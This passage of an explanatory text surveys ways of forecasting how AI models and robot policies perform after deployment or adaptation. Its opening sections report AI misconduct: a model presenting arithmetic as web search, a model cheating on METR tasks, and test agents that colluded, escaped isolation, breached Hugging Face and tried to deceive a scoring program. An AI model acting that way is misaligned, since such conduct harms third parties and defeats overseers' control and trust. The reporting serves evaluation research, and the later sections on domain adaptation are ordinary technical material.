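Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and compared forecasts with rates after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the procedure after the model's release. The next table shows in how many categories the GPT-5.4 simulation came closer to the real rate than two simpler forecasts. One was the previous model's rate, unchanged. The other was an extrapolation from prompts that had caused trouble before, which the researchers had for only some categories.

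| Categories | Closer than the previous rate | Closer than difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |
| Real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Real rate changed less | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |

OpenAI emphasises the middle row because large changes matter most when deciding on a release. But a forecaster doesn't know beforehand which categories will fall in that row, where a forecast of no change is always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. Over all 20 categories, the simulation was not significantly better than assuming no change. It was more useful for predicting the direction of change. Among the large changes for which both methods made a forecast, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts.

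The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic and presents this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also let GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own later conversations. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ be the simulated rates with the old and new conversations, and $r$ the real rate. Then

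$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r}.$$

The first factor on the right is the effect of changes in what users write, and the second is the effect of differences between the simulation and the real system. The second caused most of the largest errors. Without it, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation before release, but they can't obtain future conversations. The time between the models was short, though. Replacing OpenAI's recent conversations with a public collection raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

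These forecasts were for single chat replies. For agents, OpenAI replayed the last stage of 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to a coding agent. Another language model simulated the tools, because an untested model acting on live systems could cause the harm being studied. When the simulator had access to the original code and to records of earlier tool responses, a model trying to tell simulated runs from real ones did little better than chance. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own work in the simulation, it misbehaved at roughly the same rates as in real use. This tests the simulation, but it isn't a forecast for a new model. OpenAI also made such forecasts for GPT-5.5, but published no rates from its later use for comparison.

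The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so the rarest harms still require deliberate searches or extrapolation.

### What counts as success

The chat forecasts used the same labelling procedure to define misbehaviour before and after release. For agents on long tasks, the definition of misbehaviour can determine the result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

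| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest and highest figures resemble the limits for untested scenarios, because an attempt that ends in cheating does not show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting all such attempts as failures gives a low estimate of that ability, and counting them all as successes gives a high one. Leaving these attempts out assumes that the remaining ones are representative, and it left several of the longest tasks with no data.

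Which figure to use depends on what is being forecast. An employer who wants working software within the rules should count cheating as failure, and may also want to forecast it separately as a harm. But the rate of cheating may differ between the test and a real project, which may offer more or fewer shortcuts. According to METR, the prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

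### A test whose conditions were not as assumed

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent was supposed to work in an isolated environment, with access to software packages through an internal server. The agents were also supposed to run without some of the public product's safeguards, so that the test would measure the models' full ability. Instead of staying isolated, agents found a way to communicate through the server, reached the internet and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

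METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators had to rely for much of the analysis on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data was missing some of the activity. They found that many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. These agents looked for ways to deceive the scoring program, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked. The agents expected the scoring to include a check that OpenAI had not put in place.

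OpenAI had anticipated that an agent might try to reach the internet without permission, and its controls were meant to prevent this. It had not planned for impossible tasks or for cooperation among agents that were supposed to be separate, although there had been signs of both. Agents had left each other notes on the server in May, and in early July OpenAI shut the server down after agents took control of it. The company fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed the tests two days later, but the incident responders had not grasped the importance of the notes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

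A forecaster would count the result of such a test under the wrong conditions, because the test is listed in the records as a lone agent without internet access attempting a solvable task. Reweighting the results would not correct this error. The forecaster would also be wrong about the training conditions, because the research model had trained during a period when the message board and internet access were already available.

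Communication between agents also undermines the margins of error, which assume independent attempts. If the outcomes of any two attempts have a correlation of ρ, then $N$ attempts are worth only

$$\frac{N}{1 + (N - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 1,200 attempts would tell a forecaster about as much as 20.

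## How prediction compares with domain adaptation, style transfer and few-shot learning

When O'Brien and colleagues introduced their forecasting method in 2019, they wrote that domain adaptation, style transfer and few-shot learning "fail to predict" how a trained model will perform in conditions that differ from its tests. These techniques are meant to improve the model's performance in those conditions, whereas forecasting only estimates it. An engineer can use one of them to raise a robot's success rate from 20% to 40% without having predicted either figure.

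Adapting an agent usually means collecting data from the new conditions and calculating an error from it, and that error might serve as a forecast of how the agent will perform there.

### Restyling the sensor readings of a cutting robot

Style transfer is best known for altering pictures, for example turning a photographed horse into a zebra. Hathaway, Rastegarpanah and Stolkin (2026), in *End-to-end example-based sim-to-real RL policy transfer based on neural stylisation*, applied it to sensor readings from a robot arm that cuts different materials with a small circular saw. They first used PPO to train the arm over 32,000 simulated attempts to choose its speed, depth of cut and stiffness. Real cutting differs from the simulation partly because saws wear down and motors have some play.

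To prepare the policy for real cutting, they used recordings of 148 real runs, which had no rewards or labels:

1. A network trained on simulated runs compresses each two-second window of readings into a short code.
2. For each simulated window, the program finds the real window with the most similar code.
3. The program alters the simulated window until it has the style of the real one but still describes the same situation.
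4. A copy of the policy learns to respond to the altered window with the action that the original policy chose for the unaltered one.

Step 3 minimises a weighted sum of two losses. The content loss measures how far the window's features, which are intermediate outputs of the network, have moved from the simulated ones. The style loss compares the altered and the real window through the products

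$$G_{ij} = \sum_t F_i(t)\, F_j(t),$$

where $F_i(t)$ is the value of feature $i$ at time $t$. Because the sum covers the whole window, $G$ records which features occur together but not when.

Hathaway and colleagues tested the retrained policy on flat pieces of five materials, from foam to aluminium, with five trials per material. Compared with the original policy, it finished 0.33 seconds sooner on average, strayed 1.5 millimetres less from the planned path and met 1.27 newtons less force. When they set the path 1 millimetre too deep, the retrained policy was still faster, but the differences in force and path deviation were no longer statistically significant.

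Neither loss could have predicted these results, because both describe how the altered readings look rather than how well the saw cuts. Step 4 also assumes that an action that suits the simulated situation suits the real one, and Hathaway and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle cases where the correct action differs between the two. If real aluminium required a slower cut than simulated aluminium, the altered readings could look realistic while the policy learned to cut too fast.

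### Two minutes of movement

In *FADA*, Xie, Sobanbabu and colleagues (2026) present a few-shot method for humanoid robots that uses data from the robot's own attempts. They first trained a teacher policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, giving it information that a real robot lacks. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher. The student has a planner, which predicts what the robot's sensors should read over the next six time steps, and an *inverse dynamics model*, which chooses the actions that should produce those readings.

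When a robot carries a heavy load, the planned movement may still be right even though the old actions no longer produce it. Xie and colleagues therefore keep the planner and retrain only the inverse dynamics model, using about two minutes of the robot's movements in the new conditions. The method needs no rewards or demonstrations, because even a clumsy or failed step shows which action led to which movement.

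In two tasks on real robots, walking up and down a slope and pulling a 6-kilogram laundry basket, the average success rate rose from 20% before adaptation to 90% afterwards. Each figure comes from five attempts per task, or ten in total. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but a 95% interval for the adapted rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

The error of the inverse dynamics model looks like a possible forecast, since it fell in all five hardware tasks as performance improved. But it doesn't translate into a success rate:

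| Task | Error before (thousandths) | Success before | Error after (thousandths) | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 2.391 | 20% | 2.190 | 80% |
| Basket | 0.873 | 20% | 0.650 | 100% |

The adapted robot on the slope had more than twice the error of the unadapted robot with the basket, but succeeded four times as often. Like the transfer metric, this error may help compare versions of a policy on one task, but it doesn't give an absolute success rate. Xie and colleagues also calculated each policy's error from its movements in the new conditions, so they had to run it there first.

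Adaptation also has limits that are hard to know beforehand. Xie and colleagues loaded a simulated robot with up to 30 kilograms, after training it with at most 6. At 20 kilograms, the robot stayed up for 43% of the commanded time without adaptation and 94% with it. At 30 kilograms, the robot fell too soon to collect useful data.

Retraining every parameter of the inverse dynamics model on the same two minutes of data increased the tracking error by 10 to 29% in three simulated tasks. Adding a small correction to the model instead reduced the error by 12 to 15%.

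### One demonstration

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Arithmetic*, tried to adapt robot policies with a single demonstration. These were vision-language-action policies trained by imitation, not reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning on one demonstration tends to teach the policy that one task instead of the new conditions. Their method, DART, fine-tunes one copy of the policy on a demonstration from the new camera position and another on a demonstration of the same task from the old position. Let $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{old}}$ be the resulting changes to the original parameters $\theta_0$. In its simplest form, the adapted policy is

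$$\theta^* = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\Delta_{\text{new}} - \Delta_{\text{old}}).$$

Both changes include what the copies learned about the task. Subtracting one from the other removes most of that and leaves mainly the effect of the camera. The number α, which was 0.8 in the experiments, sets the strength of the correction. The full method also filters out parts of the changes that seem to be noise.

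| New camera position | No adaptation | Ordinary fine-tuning | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm | 43.3% | 51.7% | 81.7% |
| Simulation, small shift | 88.3% | 43.4% | 92.0% |
| Simulation, medium shift | 63.9% | 33.3% | 80.8% |
| Simulation, large shift | 11.3% | 17.8% | 64.4% |

Each success rate on the real arm comes from 60 attempts over five tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning added five successes, or 8 percentage points, less than the standard error of the difference (about 9 points). DART added 23, too many to attribute to chance.

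In simulation, ordinary fine-tuning halved the success rate after a small camera shift but improved it after a large one. An engineer who knew only that the camera had moved and that one new demonstration was available could not have predicted whether fine-tuning would help. DART improved the average in all four cases, but the gain ranged from 4 to 53 points. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that performance still suffers under severe shifts.

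### Inferring the new dynamics

Domain adaptation can leave a policy's parameters unchanged. In *DADP*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on recordings from many reinforcement-learning experts, each trained to control one version of a simulated robot. The versions differed in properties such as friction and limb length. At deployment, an encoder infers a description of the robot's dynamics from its recent movements, and the policy chooses actions to suit that description.

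The encoder learns to produce output that improves another network's predictions of the robot's next state. If it receives the steps just before that state, it can do this by encoding temporary details, such as the current swing of a leg. Wang and colleagues instead gave it steps from a different attempt by the same version of the robot, so only lasting properties could improve the prediction. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, a simple classifier could then identify the version from the encoder's output 99.3% of the time, compared with 27.9% when the encoder received the steps just before the predicted state.

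However, an agent can recognise the dynamics and still perform poorly under them. The table gives average returns for the versions used in training, new combinations of properties within the training ranges, and properties outside those ranges.

| Robot | Training versions | New, within range | New, outside range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,999 | 2,834 | 2,197 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,978 | 3,001 | 3,371 |
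| Ant | 3,052 | 3,485 | 1,903 |
| Hopper | 1,631 | 1,686 | 1,271 |

Walker2d and HalfCheetah had nearly the same return in training. Outside the training range, Walker2d's return fell by 45% and HalfCheetah's by only 15%. HalfCheetah did better on the test versions outside the range than on those inside it. Some of this variation may be due to the choice of test versions, since each group had only five and some may have been easier than others. Still, neither the training return nor whether a version was inside the range would have reliably predicted performance.

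This form of adaptation makes forecasting easier because the parameters stay the same. The encoder and policy together count as one fixed policy with a memory, so existing tests still apply. If the forecaster knows how common each combination of friction and limb length will be in use, they can reweight the test results as usual.

### A check before deployment

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) came closer to combining adaptation with prediction. Its method, UARL, uses reinforcement learning on simulated data to train a policy and several critics that estimate the policy's future reward. It trains the critics to give similar estimates on data from familiar simulations and differing estimates on data from altered ones, such as simulations with a heavier robot.

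The engineers then give the critics recordings of a different, safe policy running in the real environment. If the estimates vary by more than a set limit, the engineers don't deploy the new policy. They widen the range of simulated conditions, train further and check again.

Danesh and colleagues recorded ten runs of a safe policy for a four-legged robot. The critics' disagreement was above the limit for a policy trained with up to 1 kilogram added to or removed from the robot's body. The disagreement fell below the limit after further training with up to 3 kilograms. The new policy then completed 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and terrazzo, including with a 3-kilogram load.

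The trials support the decision to deploy the second policy, but they don't show whether the first would have failed. In a simulated test, the critics' disagreement fell as the return rose over three stages of training. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because almost anything that improves steadily during training will correlate with return. The method is useful for deciding whether to deploy or wait, but it doesn't give a success rate, so a policy just below the limit might succeed in 95% of attempts or in 80%.

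### Why the bound on target error is not a forecast

The strongest case against O'Brien and colleagues' claim comes from the theory of domain adaptation for supervised classifiers. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied when a classifier trained in one set of conditions, the *source*, will work in another, the *target*. Their well-known bound on the error of a classifier $h$, which *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) gives as the motivation for a popular adaptation method, is

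$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S, T) + \lambda.$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates in the source and the target. The term $\tfrac{1}{2} d(S,T)$ is the largest difference between how often two classifiers disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target, for any pair that the learning method could produce. Forecasters can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, because disagreement doesn't depend on the correct answers. λ is the lowest possible sum of source and target error for a single classifier.

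The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the classifier with this lowest sum. In the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + P_T(h \ne h^*).$$

By the definition of $d$, the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} d(S,T)$ higher in the target than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so $P_S(h \ne h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these inequalities gives the bound, with $\lambda = \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*)$. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) derives $\lambda$ from similar inequalities.

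Suppose a network judges from photographs whether a robot can lift a box, and it is wrong about 5% of boxes in the old warehouse. Two new warehouses have boxes that look exactly like the old ones. In warehouse A they also weigh the same. In warehouse B, 40% of the boxes have different contents, so those that were light enough to lift are now too heavy, and those that were too heavy are now light enough. Any classifier gives the same answer to the same photograph, so it must be wrong about each of these boxes in either the old warehouse or warehouse B, and λ is therefore at least 40%. If some classifier could judge all the old boxes correctly, the figures are as follows.

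| | Warehouse A | Warehouse B |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 5% | 5% |
| Half the divergence | 0 | 0 |
| Joint error λ | 0 | 40% |
| Bound on target error | 5% | 45% |
| True target error | 5% | 35 to 45% |

The bound holds in both warehouses, but a forecaster who has only photographs from the new one can't tell which column applies. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls the λ term "nonestimable", and *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that there is no guarantee for the target if λ is too large.

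Even when λ is zero, the bound can be useless. If someone paints a white wall green, a flexible learning method could produce two networks that agree on every picture with a white wall and disagree on every picture with a green one. Half the divergence is then 100%, so the bound on the error is 105%, even though the paint may not change the network's answers.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a bound that replaces λ with the distance between the correct labelling rules in the source and the target, but the forecaster has to know the target's rule to calculate that distance. Anyone with enough labelled target examples to estimate λ or this distance could test the classifier on them instead. With 400 labelled photographs, the measured error would have a 95% margin of at most 5 percentage points.

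Adaptation can also change λ. Many methods reduce the divergence by training a network to represent source and target inputs in the same way. But if the network does this by discarding information it needs to answer correctly, λ rises. The measurable part of the bound then improves, while the classifier may get worse.

For agents there is a further gap, because the bound, like the accuracy estimates for classifiers, concerns single answers rather than whole attempts.

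O'Brien and colleagues' claim therefore holds for the prediction they meant, a success rate for stated conditions. But "fail" is a little harsh for techniques that were meant to do something else, and they overlook guarantees that hold if λ is known to be small. UARL also shows that developers can build a basic check into an adaptation method.

### Adapted policies need new tests

Let π be the original policy and π′ the adapted one. The difference between their success rates in the same conditions is

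$$D(\pi') - D(\pi) = P(\pi \text{ fails}, \pi' \text{ succeeds}) - P(\pi \text{ succeeds}, \pi' \text{ fails}).$$

Tests of π limit how much adaptation can gain, because at most it can turn every failed attempt into a success. They don't limit the losses in the same way, since π′ might fail wherever π succeeded. In Kang and colleagues' simulation with a small camera shift, the original policy's 88% success rate would have been 45 points too high as a forecast for the policy after ordinary fine-tuning. The Safety Function required new tests of the robot arm for the same reason.

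Engineers can rerun the old tests with the adapted policy and reweight the results, but this helps only if those tests cover the new conditions. Engineers often adapt a policy because the old tests don't cover them.

The data collected for adaptation is useful for prediction, but it describes the original policy. Two minutes of a humanoid's movements in the new conditions show how often it fell before the retraining. Off-policy evaluation can sometimes use such data to estimate the adapted policy's return, preferably with data that wasn't used in the retraining. When this isn't possible, the adapted policy needs its own trials. Measuring a success rate near 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 independent attempts, which may be many more than adaptation requires.

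### Restyling the input of a fixed policy

O'Brien and colleagues mention that style transfer can also make a new scene look like a familiar one. A program could turn night images into day images before passing them to a policy trained in daylight. The policy doesn't change, so its old tests may still be useful.

If the new conditions differ only in appearance and the conversion is perfect, the old success rate still applies. If the conversion sometimes makes the policy choose a different action, the simulation lemma's reasoning limits how much the success rate can change. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a different action at each step, the success rate over 100 steps changes by at most 9.5 points. Engineers could estimate this chance without running the robot at night, by photographing the same scenes in daylight and at night and comparing the policy's choices. The scenes would have to resemble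 those the robot will encounter.

Conversion cannot restore information that the camera never captured. If a box is invisible in the dark, the program may draw an empty floor in its place. Conversion also cannot change the dynamics, so a wet floor remains slippery even if the converted image shows it dry.

Style transfer can be one step in a forecast, although converting the images doesn't produce a forecast by itself. RoboART and the Veo experiments edited familiar images to look like new conditions, then estimated how a fixed policy would perform in those conditions.

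### What each approach needs and provides

| Approach | Data from the new conditions | What changes | Result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style transfer, as used by Hathaway and colleagues | Recorded runs without rewards | Training data, then the policy | A retrained policy | Its success rate |
| Few-shot learning, as used by Xie and colleagues and Kang and colleagues | Minutes of movement or one demonstration | Some or all of the policy's parameters | An adapted policy | Whether it is better, and by how much |
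| Inferred dynamics, as used by Wang and colleagues | The agent's latest steps during use | The inferred description of the dynamics | Actions suited to that description | The return under new dynamics |
| Simulated adaptation with a check, as used by Danesh and colleagues | Recorded runs of a safe policy | The policy and the range of simulations | An adapted policy and a signal to deploy or wait | Its success rate |
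| Reweighting | How often each kind of scenario occurs | Nothing | Rates of success and harm | Effects of unrecorded properties and untested scenarios |
| Anomaly and confidence methods | Unlabelled or edited observations | Nothing | An estimated success rate or accuracy | Whether unfamiliar inputs lead to failure |
| Off-policy evaluation | Another policy's records, with outcomes | Nothing | An estimated return | Results of actions missing from the records |
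| Simulators and world models | A description or picture of the scene | Nothing | A simulated success rate | The model's error, without real trials |

Forecasting and adaptation can also support each other. A forecast can show where new demonstrations are most needed, as in the RoboART experiment, and forecasters can then assess the adapted policy like any other.

### Deploy, adapt or refuse

Suppose a company wants to use its warehouse robot for 10,000 deliveries on the crowded floor. All the figures here are invented. Each successful delivery saves $2 and each failure costs $8, so the robot breaks even at a success rate of 80%. If the rate is $p$, deploying it brings in

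$$10{,}000 \times [\,2p - 8(1 - p)\,] = 100{,}000\,p - 80{,}000 \text{ dollars.}$$

A forecast of 84% with an interval from 76% to 92% therefore means an expected gain of $4,000, with a range from a $4,000 loss to a $12,000 gain.

Adapting the robot would cost $3,000, and 100 trials of the adapted policy on the crowded floor would cost another $1,000. The engineers think adaptation is equally likely to produce a success rate of 94% or 70%. Deploying the adapted robot without trials would lose $1,000 on average, because a 70% success rate would be so costly. With the trials, the company can tell which outcome it got and go back to the original policy if the rate is 70%. It would then gain $14,000 in the good case and $4,000 in the bad one, an average of $9,000, or $5,000 after subtracting the $4,000 spent on adaptation and trials. This is slightly better than deploying the original policy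 at once.

The next table repeats the calculation for two other forecasts and for a case where adaptation has only a one-in-four chance of success. If neither policy is worth using, the company can choose not to deploy the robot and earn nothing.

| Forecast and interval | Deploy now | Adapt and test, 1 in 2 chance | Adapt and test, 1 in 4 chance | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (86 to 94%) | $10,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | Deploy |
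| 84% (76 to 92%) | $4,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | Adapt at 1 in 2, deploy at 1 in 4 |
| 60% (50 to 70%) | −$20,000 | $3,000 | −$500 | Adapt at 1 in 2, refuse at 1 in 4 |

The forecast for the original policy is enough to make the decision in the first row only. The decisions in the other two rows also depend on the chance that adaptation will work, which that forecast doesn't provide. The width of the interval matters too. A company that could not afford any loss would not immediately deploy the robot in the second row, because its success rate might be as low as 76%.

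Harmful failures need a separate limit, because savings on deliveries don't make up for injuries. Suppose the company allows at most one harmful failure in 1,000 deliveries, and the robot has completed 1,000 representative trials without one. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harm is then about 0.3%, three times what the company allows, so the company should not deploy the robot even if the forecast success rate is 90%. About 3,000 trials without harm would be enough. If the engineers adapt the policy after 2,000 of them, they have to start the count again.
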